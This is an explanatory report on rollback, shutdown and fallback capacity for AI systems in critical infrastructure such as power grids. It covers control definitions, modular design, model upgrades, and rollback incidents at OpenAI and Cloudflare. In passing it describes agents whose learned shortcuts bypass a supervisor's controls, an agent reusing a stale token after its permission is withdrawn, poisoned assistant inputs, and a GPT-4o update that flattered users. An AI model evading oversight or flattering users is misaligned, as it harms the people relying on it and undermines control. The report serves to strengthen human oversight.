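# Rollback capacity and reversibility requirements for critical AI infrastructure

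## What reversibility means for a deployed AI system

For a deployed AI system, reversibility is the practical ability to withdraw it, replace it or restore an earlier version in time and at a bearable cost, while the service that depends on it continues. Reversibility matters most in critical infrastructure. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, uses "critical infrastructure" for physical and organisational systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services, such as energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. An AI system itself becomes critical infrastructure once its failure or removal would interrupt a service of this kind.

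On a regional power grid, supply has to match demand from one moment to the next, so the grid operator tells power stations and batteries how much to produce. Suppose an AI system takes over part of this work by forecasting demand and sending out new production targets every five minutes. This hypothetical system goes further than the uses that recent reporting describes. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities that use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service.

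AI is moving closer to the control room, though. According to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026), the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents software that lets AI agents run simulations for transmission companies under human oversight. Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have published voluntary advice on AI in industrial control, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They recommend limiting arrangements in which AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop.

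The provider of a system like the one in the example develops or supplies it, and the deployer, here the grid company, uses it to run a service. Much of the control over which version runs depends on who holds the model weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, because anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. If the grid company reaches the model over the internet, the provider keeps the weights and much of the power to restore an old version or keep the current one running.

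Engineers who plan for outages set two limits in advance. The recovery time objective is the longest that a service may stay down. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the service may lose, measured in time. If it is fifteen minutes, the latest saved copy must never be more than fifteen minutes old. The tolerable outage may be a few minutes or less for a system that balances a grid, but would probably be a few days for a model that ranks maintenance jobs.

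### Five separate abilities

When something goes wrong, a grid company may need to stop its AI system, restore an earlier version, replace it with a different system, undo what it has done, or run the grid without it. A company can easily have some of these abilities and lack others.

To stop the system, the company cuts its connection to the power stations, and no more targets go out. Even if this works as planned, it can lead to a blackout, because the power stations hold their last targets while evening demand climbs. If nobody takes over the balancing, the shortfall grows until automatic protection disconnects customers. Some machines have a safe state, a condition in which people can leave them without causing harm after control ends. A lift, for example, can stop at the next floor and open its doors. A grid under load has no such state. The company may also be unable to stop the system.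 CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to function. It advises operators to agree with their suppliers on when operators can switch such features off, and to keep that control themselves.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version or state that worked. CISA tells operators to maintain a known good state so that they can judge when to restore from a backup. How much rollback helps depends on where the fault lies. In a scenario from Thapa and colleagues, a transmission company uses a supplier's AI assistant that reads engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the layout of the grid. An attacker corrupts one of its inputs, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A tired operator accepts it, and other tools reuse the false information. Rollback removes the cause if the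 attacker came in through a model update, but if the attacker altered a document, the older version will read the same document and may well give the same advice. In either case, rollback does not reverse the switching action or remove the false information from the other tools.

Replacement takes longer. Even if the grid company has tested a rival product and has a contract that lets it leave, it may still need months to switch. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of how institutions keep control over AI, describes the work of leaving a cloud provider: rewriting applications, moving large datasets, rebuilding custom-trained models and retraining staff. Replacement is a real option when the company has months to prepare, but not when it needs to act immediately.

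Undoing an AI system's actions means reversing their effects outside the system. The company can cancel an order that has not yet taken effect, or recharge a battery that the system drained too early, but it cannot undo an hour-long power loss at a hospital. Reversal also requires knowing what happened, and an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. An operator can also test an action before it reaches any equipment. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes Grid-Agent, a research system that runs proposed repairs in an isolated environment, checks them with a separate validation agent and can roll them back before accepting them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that control over irreversible decisions is meaningful only if someone can prevent or constrain them beforehand. *Avoiding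 the iron cage of AI technocracy* (2025) similarly proposes judging each use of AI in digital identity and payment systems by the harm it might cause and whether that harm is reversible. Being able to undo actions does not ensure that a company can stop the system, which could keep issuing new orders while staff reverse earlier ones.

Running without the AI requires a fallback that can provide the service: a simpler program, a different model, or people. *Assured autonomy* (2025) sketches a series of fallback steps for power grids, starting with a cautious schedule for the power stations, then automatic protection, and in the extreme case controlled load shedding, in which the operator deliberately cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. A control room with a sound fallback can keep supplying most customers even if the provider has deleted the old model and no rival product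 is ready. However, fallbacks decay, partly because staff lose manual skills they no longer use. New York has begun to audit utilities' use of AI, and regulators there cite a risk in "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

All five abilities also need somebody with the authority to use them. Tran imagines two hospitals, neither of which can change course in practice. At one, an oversight committee can order an AI system suspended, but the hospital has no safe way of working without it. The other could move to a different system without technical trouble, but no responsible body there has to consider a well-founded complaint. *Who Can Say No?* makes the same distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can actually monitor, constrain or stop a system, and institutional control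 is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to do so.

### Han and Boyle's definition

Stopping a system conflicts with keeping its service going, so a useful definition of reversibility has to account for both. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) offers one. The paper is about multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a job, share memory and repair one another's failures, but its test can also be applied to a single agent.

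The definition starts from a supervisor, the person or body with authority to intervene. Let h stand for the history of the system so far, together with the present state of its agents, their memories, their delegated permissions and their surroundings. Let A(h) be the set of interventions that the supervisor is authorised to make and has the resources to carry out at that point. For each intervention J, Han and Boyle define two quantities:

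- Risk(J) is the worst-case probability that a specified prohibited effect still occurs within a fixed period. The worst case ranges over a declared list of ways in which the agents might adapt, repair their connections or combine, and over outside disturbances.
- Service(J) is the amount of useful service that remains when the system operates as intended under the intervention.

Someone then has to choose a ceiling ε for the risk and a floor u for the service. The feasible interventions are those that respect both limits:

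F(h) = { J in A(h) : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u }

As a system learns and changes, it stays reversible as long as F(h) contains at least one intervention at every step. That intervention can differ from step to step, so the supervisor can retire an old control once another feasible one is in place.

One example is a delivery business run by AI agents. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every delivery needs a new route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it while deliveries elsewhere continue. As the agents improve, checkers save verified routes as reusable plans, and repair agents learn to restore failed relays. Deliveries speed up, and every routine check finds no problems. But the next time the supervisor closes a region, vehicles still enter it, because a checker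 has sent a stored plan through a repaired relay to a dispatcher. Every agent has acted within its role. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but this no longer stops the deliveries.

Han and Boyle contrast this with a business that learns in the same way but adds a dispatch gate before the old control stops being effective. The gate, which is the interface that sends vehicles out, accepts a request only with a current authorisation for the region concerned. Stored plans do no harm there because they can't move vehicles without an authorisation. Han and Boyle give no figures, but invented ones show how the test classifies the cases. Suppose ε is 1% and u is 80% of normal deliveries.

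| Intervention | Risk of a delivery into the closed region | Deliveries elsewhere | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 90% | Yes |
| Withholding routes, after they learn | 40% | 90% | No |
| Dispatch gate, after they learn | 0.5% | 85% | Yes |
| Total shutdown | 0% | 0% | No |

In a total shutdown, no vehicle leaves the depot, so none can enter the closed region. The risk is zero, which is below any ceiling the supervisor might choose, but the service is also zero, which is too little to meet any floor above zero. An off switch alone therefore never makes a system reversible under this definition, although Han and Boyle accept shutdown as a legitimate outcome when there is no safe way to restart.

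Whether disconnection brings the risk to zero depends on which effect the supervisor has prohibited, and zero risk is easier to reach in the delivery business than on a power grid. If a grid's supervisor prohibits harmful commands from the AI system, disconnecting the system brings the risk to zero. If the prohibited effect is a blackout, disconnecting the system may raise the risk, because the system also stops balancing the grid. A grid company would have to decide which effect it means before it could use the formula.

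The definition covers four of the five abilities, since stopping part of a system, restoring an older version, replacing it and switching to a fallback are all candidates for J. It leaves out the fifth, undoing. Han and Boyle focus on whether a system can produce an effect in future, and they note that physical consequences and learned knowledge may persist.

They also distinguish an effective intervention from a justified one, meaning one that the supervisor can show works. The dispatch gate may work, but if the records omit that one agent handed its dispatch authority to another, the supervisor cannot show this, because the records would look the same if the second agent were bypassing the gate.

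The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It proposes studies that would compare growth with no controls, with fixed gates, with periodic reassessment and with planned handovers from one control to the next. Nobody has yet shown how to estimate a worst-case risk for a live grid or hospital, and Han and Boyle concede that adding the gate is easy once the bypass is known, but that identifying the bypass in advance is hard. For now, the definition gives a deployer a reason to test whether a control still has its effect, rather than only whether it still operates.

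### Why the option has value

David Collingridge described this problem in a 1980 book as the dilemma of control, now often called the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies his words to AI: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that change is slow and expensive. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used stock-trading program. Regulators who step in early have little information to go on, but if they wait for better information, stepping in may no longer work.

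According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, much of Collingridge's advice for dealing with the dilemma was to prefer technologies in which mistakes are cheap to correct. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost, and he favoured options with low fixed costs where nobody can estimate the control cost. He also listed signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. An AI model looks flexible on lead time, since a company can install new software in days, but the staff routines, data feeds and neighbouring tools that develop around the model may become as hard to change as a power station.

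In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument about whether to develop a piece of natural land. The owner can't undo development, but can preserve the land now and decide next year, when they will know more. Simply comparing expected benefits therefore overstates the case for developing now, even for an owner who is indifferent to risk, because it leaves out the value of being able to act on what the owner will learn, which is called option value. Tran applies the idea, without the mathematics, to the practical alternatives that remain after an institution commits to a technology.

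A small example shows the size of the effect. An AI system brings a gain of 100 if it is sound, which has a probability of 0.8, and a loss of 300 if it is not. Its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. Now add a rollback path that limits the loss to 50. The expected value rises to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50, or 70. If the path works only 60% of the time, the average loss from an unsound system is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 300, or 150, and the expected value is 80 − 30, or 50. In general the path adds 50 multiplied by the probability that it works. The benefit also depends on how likely the system is to be sound in the first place:

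| Chance that the system is sound | No rollback path | Path works 60% of the time | Path always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −20 | 25 | 55 |
| 80% | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 95% | 80 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| 99% | 96 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

In the top row, the system is worth deploying with a rollback path, even an unreliable one, but not without one. Reversibility can therefore be a reason to adopt AI sooner.

The 60% has to account for detecting the fault in time as well as for the machinery of rollback. If monitoring catches only half of all faults, a path that works 60% of the time helps in 30% of cases and adds 15 instead of 30. The figure should also reflect how often the path works when the main system has just failed, which may be less often than on an ordinary day if both share a data feed or a supplier. Tran regards a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as better evidence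 of this than paper assurances such as a list of alternative suppliers or a contractual right to terminate. Regular testing can also raise the figure.

### The case against paying for it

Reversibility costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. The grid company would pay for a second system or a staffed control room to duplicate the AI system's work. Tran accepts that retained staff, compatible interfaces, migration tests and fallbacks may reduce efficiency in the short term, and that an institution cannot remove every dependency. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that many small units keep more choices open than a few large ones but give up economies of scale. Han and Boyle expect their dispatch gate to impair service somewhat and require transition effort, but they have not measured how much.

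If the company holds back a sound system until the rollback path is ready, its customers also go without the benefit while they wait. Suppose that in the example the delay cuts the gain from 100 to 70. With a path that works 60% of the time, the expected value falls from 50 to 26, which is only 6 more than the company would get by deploying at once with no path. Standby staff could easily cost more than 6. If the system is 99% likely to be sound, the same path adds 1.5 to the expected value before subtracting expenses and losses from delay.

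This argument seems right for low-stakes uses, and a utility has little reason to keep a full duplicate of its customer-service chatbot. It is weaker for systems like the one that balances the grid, because it depends on the estimate that the system is sound, and that estimate is least reliable at the start of a deployment, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. The result also depends on who does the calculation. Han and Boyle point out that those who gain from a faster system may not be the ones who bear its risk. If the grid company would bear only a tenth of any loss, a rollback path worth 30 to the region is worth 3 to the company, and the company, counting only its own losses, may reasonably decide to do without it.

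## Building AI systems from replaceable parts

How much work it takes to provide a rollback path depends heavily on how the parts of a system fit together. If a grid company's forecasting, prompts, model and control commands all sit in one program written around one supplier's model, replacing any of them means reworking the others. If the parts are separate and the connections between them are agreed, staff can in principle change one part without reworking the rest. Engineers call such a design modular and the connections interfaces.

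### Three arguments for modules

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI research, made the general case in 1962 in *The Architecture of Complexity*, with a parable about two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles a watch in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever a customer interrupts. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and then joins them, so an interruption undoes only the subassembly he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Hora completes a subassembly about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), while Tempus completes a watch in about 4 of every 100,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Simon called systems like Hora's nearly decomposable. Their parts interact strongly within each subassembly and weakly between subassemblies, so each subassembly behaves almost independently in the short run, but the weak interactions add up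 over longer periods.

David Parnas's 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The first has a separate module for each step: reading the text, rearranging it, sorting it and printing it. In the second, each module hides a design decision from the rest, such as how the program stores lines in memory. Both versions work, but changing the storage format affects every module in the first and only one in the second. Parnas's rule, information hiding, is to put whatever is likely to change behind an interface that reveals as little of it as possible. In an AI deployment, the model is likely to change, so it belongs behind such an interface. According to trackers cited in Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026), the life of a commercial model has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12.

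In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark argue that modules give designers the option to accept or reject each change separately. Suppose an upgrade improves demand forecasting by 4 units and worsens the handling of outages by 3. A company gains 1 if it has to take the whole upgrade, but 4 if it can take the forecasting alone. In their simplest model, designers try one new version of each of n equal, independent modules and keep it only if it beats the old one. The expected gain is then √n times the gain from an undivided system. Four modules double the gain, but doubling it again takes sixteen, and every extra module adds interfaces to design and test. Machine learning components also often aren't independent, as the model assumes.

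### What the interfaces have to fix

A system that sends production targets to power stations would have roughly seven layers. Sensors measure demand and frequency. A retrieval component looks up manuals and incident notes, and a model reads all this and follows instructions called prompts. The model can call tools, such as a program that simulates power flows. Permissions limit what the model may do, and machinery called actuators carries out its commands.

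| Layer | What a stable interface has to fix |
|---|---|
| Sensors and data | Units, time stamps, update rate, and how a missing reading appears |
| Retrieval | The source and date of every passage, and access to the original text |
| Model | Format of requests and replies, exact version, time limit, error signals |
| Prompts | The meaning of the task, separate from wording that suits one supplier |
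| Tools | Types and units of inputs and outputs, and whether a call changes anything outside |
| Permissions | Which role may do what, until when, and how soon a withdrawal takes effect |
| Actuators | Permitted commands, upper and lower limits, and what happens when no command arrives |

Designers can easily specify the format of data and forget to specify its meaning. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a live system in which one data source switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. Both are valid numbers, and a monitoring agent caught the change only because the values had shifted as a group. The same system keeps its agent independent of any particular tool version, so operators can return to an older tool by changing the configuration, though they have not yet needed to.

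*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, splits each prompt into the meaning of the task, the structure of the output and the supplier's conventions. The researchers found that the meaning carried over reliably from model to model, but the other two parts needed adapting. Retrieval systems also have parts that may not carry over. Many index documents as lists of numbers computed by one model, which a different model may be unable to use. A company that keeps the original text can rebuild the index.

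Permission failures can be harder to notice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a supervisor withdraws a permission but the agent keeps using a login token issued before the change. The interface at the actuators determines what happens after a disconnection. Power stations that hold their last target indefinitely can cause the blackout described earlier. If each target instead expires after ten minutes and the station then follows a cautious schedule, the outcome no longer depends on which model sent the target.

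### The model gateway

A model gateway is a program that sits between a company's applications and the models they use. An application sends its request to an internal name, such as "demand-forecast". The gateway looks up the model assigned to that name, adds the supplier's access key, translates the request into the supplier's format, and translates the reply back. It also records which version produced the reply. If the model fails or takes too long, the gateway can pass the request to a standby. Staff can change models by editing one entry in the gateway's table, without changing the applications.

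Few developers work this way. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had marked for retirement, and matched 5,139 of them to an official announcement. Of the changes involving models already shut down, 94% required edits to the source code because developers had written the model's name directly into it. Only 3% occurred in code that already had a gateway or similar layer.

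The figures hardly support Kim's conclusion that such a layer makes the repair smaller. The median change added 20 lines where a layer existed and 8 where none did. Larger applications may be more likely to have a layer, in which case the comparison shows little either way. The share of repairs made after the shutdown date was also similar, at 70% with a layer and 72% without one. This makes sense, since a layer makes a switch easy to carry out but doesn't make anyone prepare for it. The sample consists of public projects, which are very different from control-room systems, and two people who checked 300 of the matched changes agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations.

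The size of the job depends more on how the rest of the application uses the model. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 added lines, those with agents or tools 63, those with retrieval 155, and those built on a fine-tuned model 693. Fine-tuning is further training on a company's own data, and the results often work only with the model that was fine-tuned. Gu, Fu and colleagues found in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* that small fine-tuned add-ons often lose much of their performance when the underlying model changes.

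Kim also found a danger in automatic fallbacks. Some applications caught the error from a retired model and substituted a made-up result. One that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A gateway that silently repeats the last good forecast would mislead a control room in the same way, so it has to report that the model failed.

### Why a clean interface is not enough

Parnas could change how his program stored lines because the other modules depended only on getting the right lines back. A learned model has no equally exact specification. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the consequence in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Machine-learning systems mix signals, so changing one input can change the weight given to every other input. Sculley and his colleagues called this entanglement and summarized it as "Changing Anything Changes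 Everything".

Suppose the grid company's forecasting model runs 3% too high, and engineers have tuned the next program to subtract 3%. A new model with no bias forecasts better and follows the same interface, but it makes the targets 3% too low. Sculley and colleagues warned about chains of such corrections and about undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's output without the model owners' knowledge. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model changes an agent's behaviour immediately, while the monitors remain calibrated to the old model.

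Even a model that improves on average gets some cases wrong that its predecessor got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) named these negative flips and defined their rate as the number of such cases divided by the number of all cases. Take a model that is right 90% of the time and a replacement that is right 92% of the time, and try both on 1,000 cases:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
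|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new model fixes 5% of cases and breaks 3%, for a net gain of 2 points. This breakdown cannot be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone, which are consistent with any rate of negative flips from 0 to 8%. A system that sends a target every five minutes sends 288 a day, and about 9 of those would be newly wrong. Operators may have learned where the old model fails and may check those cases by hand, but they have no reason to check the new ones. If a new error does more than five-thirds as much harm as an old one, the upgrade does net harm.

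Recent commercial upgrades have improved models on some questions and made them worse on others. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. On graduate-level knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 2.3 points higher on average than GPT-5.4, but it was reliably better on 8.2% of questions and reliably worse on 5.0%. All nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark contained changes in both directions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the same procedure found practically no changes when they shuffled the version labels at random. The shares would probably be lower on routine work, since Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that the models had not yet mastered. *MUSCLE*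 (2024) found that updates with smaller overall gains caused more errors on questions the old model had answered correctly.

Some of the damage affects only formatting. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below it when marking ignored surface format. A person would barely notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format would fail. In a small manual test of several Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) also found that one wrapped its output in extra data and another wrote JavaScript where the earlier code was Python. A gateway can repair some formatting errors, but not the errors on the 5.0% of knowledge questions, where formatting played almost no part.

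One possible remedy is to keep the old model running and send it the cases that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this on small open models. No single warning sign, such as low confidence, worked across tasks and updates. When they sent the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model, only one of the three examples they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model corrected some errors but gave wrong answers to about as many cases that the new one had right.

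### Moving prompts and agents to another model

Prompts carry assumptions about the model they were written for. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measured the effect by searching for the best prompt for each of several models and then trying it on the others. These are results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems:

| Prompt tuned for | Model that used it | Score | Score with that model's own best prompt |
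|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 | 92.27% | 98.37% |
| GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | 68.70% | 79.47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | 96.95% | 99.39% |

The worst loss came from moving to a weaker model, which is a problem for fallback because a standby is often smaller and cheaper than the main model. But these models are now old, and other experiments found smaller effects. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned prompts between models on 400 reasoning questions, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average compared with the receiving model's ordinary prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt that helped its own model most made five of seven others worse, while a prompt tuned for a different model improved all seven. How much a prompt helps the model it was tuned for is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help others.

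Adapting prompts is getting easier. Venkataraman and colleagues' automatic translation matched human experts on a large task of extracting product details, with 97% less manual work. However, there was little to gain from adapting prompts on that task. On one Amazon model, a standard prompt scored 75.1% on their combined measure of errors and omissions, and a translated one scored 76.5%.

Replacing the model in an agent is more complicated, because the new model continues from the record of what the old one did. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the model partway through long shopping, travel planning and web search tasks, and found that the new model began to behave like the old one. A 27-billion-parameter model normally mentioned checking its work more often than a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. When it continued from the smaller model's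 record of a shopping task, it mentioned checking almost as rarely as the smaller model did.

With that raw history, the large model completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks on average. With a summary it completed 29.9%, still less than when it had done all the earlier work itself. Summaries hurt the small model when it took over from the large one. It completed 28.6% of tasks with the large model's full history and 14.7% with a summary. This suggests that a company rolling back from a poor model to a better one should hand over a summary of recent work instead of the full log. The experiment compared weaker models with stronger ones, and it is not yet known whether the habits of a faulty or compromised model spread in the same way.

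Some transfers go smoothly. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) moved agents between three models and found that their compliance with instructions differed by at most 3.3 points. *HarnessNet* (2026) tuned an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings, around one small model. Two replacement models, which failed most of the test tasks on their own, succeeded on 69% and 50% of them with that harness. The evidence as a whole doesn't support a general estimate of how much performance is lost by switching models, so a deployer would have to measure the loss for its own models and tasks.

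### No dependency that blocks rollback or shutdown

Even a system with well-designed modules can contain a connection that makes rollback impossible. Carlucci and colleagues turned this problem into a requirement in a June 2026 study of a generic AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for finding accidents caused by interactions between parts as well as by broken parts.

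The method starts from losses that the organisation will not accept. The analysis lists six, including loss of revenue, loss of reputation and loss of human control over internal infrastructure. It then identifies eight hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses under the worst conditions. One hazard is that the architecture creates dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the architecture must create no such dependency, technical or operational, at any point during operation.

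Two further constraints apply when prevention fails. If a blocking dependency appears anyway, the company must detect it and restore its ability to roll back and shut down the AI system before the system may continue safety-relevant actions. If losses have already occurred, the company must stop or isolate the system by other means, such as cutting its network connection, and then redesign its architecture before using the system again.

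This derivation is logical and involves no measurement, so it shows what must hold if the hazard is real, but not how often such dependencies occur or what removing them would require. The authors worked from public documents and note that other analysts would plausibly list different hazards. Applying the constraint to a power grid also extends it beyond the case they studied. Still, the constraint adds something practical to Han and Boyle's definition, which requires a feasible intervention at every step. Engineers can look for dependencies before anything goes wrong.

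The grid company would start its search by listing everything that rollback and shutdown depend on. Staff would then check each item for three problems. The new release may have changed it, for instance by converting a database to a format that the old model can't read. The AI system may control it, as when the command to stop an agent travels over a network that the agent manages. Or the model's supplier may also provide it, as with the login service that the fallback program uses.

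### What modularity costs

Consultants recommend modular design partly because of one study. Bain & Company's *Resilience by Design* (2026) cites Harvard Business School research as finding that companies with more modular data architectures coped better with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Bain does not give the title, but the description fits *Data Governance, Interoperability and Standardization*, a working paper by Sam Cao and Marco Iansiti listed in Harvard Business School's *Publications*. The paper follows the largest US financial companies before and after enforcement began in 2018. Companies lost less revenue and cut their technology budgets less if their departments shared data through published interfaces and used standard software to manage access.

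That finding is narrower than one about modularity, and an earlier paper by the same researchers used "modular" to mean nearly the opposite. In 2022 Cao and Iansiti described a "modular approach to cloud adoption" that left companies with many small services and data that could not move between them. Among companies heavily exposed to the GDPR, they found revenues 30% lower and blamed the resulting data silos. The two papers are compatible if shared interfaces provide the benefit and separation alone does harm, which is close to what Parnas argued. Neither paper tested replacing AI models.

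Tightly integrated systems can also perform much better. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) ran the same models in four agent harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code, its developer's own harness, and 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects gaps of 34 to 48 points between a harness made for software tasks and a general-purpose one. Training seems to be part of the reason. In *DCAS* (2026), a model fine-tuned for programming fell from 49.7% in a familiar harness to 20.4% in an unfamiliar one, while the underlying models varied less without the fine-tuning. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that the same interface can be easy for one model and hard for another, so no neutral harness suits them all.

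Some models largely avoid this penalty. GLM-5.1's scores in PolyWorkBench varied by less than 0.01, and DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its own model held up well across eight configurations. A deployer that expects to change harnesses could reasonably choose a slightly weaker model that behaves the same in all of them.

Each extra layer also adds delay. If a gateway adds 50 milliseconds to a call and an agent makes 100 calls in a row, the delay is 5 seconds. That is acceptable when targets go out every five minutes, but automatic protection that has to act within a fraction of a second should not depend on a gateway. Reliability is the bigger concern. Suppose the gateway and each of two independent models are available 99.9% of the time. At least one model is then available 99.9999% of the time, but every request still passes through the gateway, so the system is available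 about 99.9% of the time, no better than one model without a gateway. Adding a gateway and a second model improves availability only if the gateway is more reliable than the models or if applications can bypass it.

The gateway is also an attractive target because it holds the keys to every supplier and handles every request. An attacker who controls it can alter the answers from any model. Thapa and colleagues list the software that links models to other programs, and the channels that deliver updates, among the entry points for attackers. Limits enforced at the actuators help, provided the gateway cannot change them.

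Finally, modules that look separate may depend on the same model. A company might use one program to propose targets, another to check them and a third as the fallback, and find that all three call the same supplier's model. Suppose the proposer and the checker each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 cases. If half of each one's failures come from a flaw in a shared model, they fail together about once in 200. Thapa and colleagues warn that such shared dependencies can also link otherwise unrelated organisations. Using a separate model for the checker would reduce the risk, but the company would have to tune and test its prompts for that model as well, and repeat the work whenever either supplier retires a version.

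## Returning to an earlier model version

If a new model version turns out to be worse, a deployer can usually go back to the old one until the supplier retires it. Going back takes six steps: staff notice a fault, decide to revert, send traffic to the old version, restore the data and settings it needs, check that it works, and deal with what the faulty version has already produced. In the cases below, finding the fault often took longer than redirecting the traffic, which is the step people usually think of as rollback.

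### Two rollbacks, step by step

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
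| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI had missed the problem before release. The results of its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Baldwin and Clark's argument for modules relies on designers being able to judge each change separately, which OpenAI could not do here.

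The new prompt was a stopgap that OpenAI could apply faster than it could replace the model, though neither change affected the advice that people had already received. OpenAI replaced the model slowly to keep the service stable. On 29 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that free users were back on the old version while paid users were still waiting, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

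The internet company Cloudflare had a very different fault on 18 November 2025. Its network sits between websites and their visitors, and a machine-learning model scores each request for signs that it comes from a bot. The model depends on a file of traits to consider, normally about 60. A change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The file exceeded a limit of 200 entries, and the software that routes traffic crashed. According to the monitoring company ThousandEyes, the outage affected X, OpenAI and Anthropic, among many others.

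The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test caught them three minutes later. Engineers became confident at 13:37 that the file was the cause. They finished testing an earlier copy at 14:24 and had it in place worldwide by 14:30. Finding the cause took 129 minutes and restoring the file took 53, including only 6 for the worldwide release.

The diagnosis was slow partly because the fault came and went. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes from a database that was only partly updated, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. This looked like an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted separately, happened to go down too. The permissions change had gone live at 11:05, and a single log of recent changes might have helped engineers find it sooner. Cloudflare has since made such a log compulsory.

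At 13:05 engineers had also moved two services to an older version of the routing software. This reduced the damage, but the older version had trouble with the same file. It gave every request a score of zero instead of crashing, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away real visitors.

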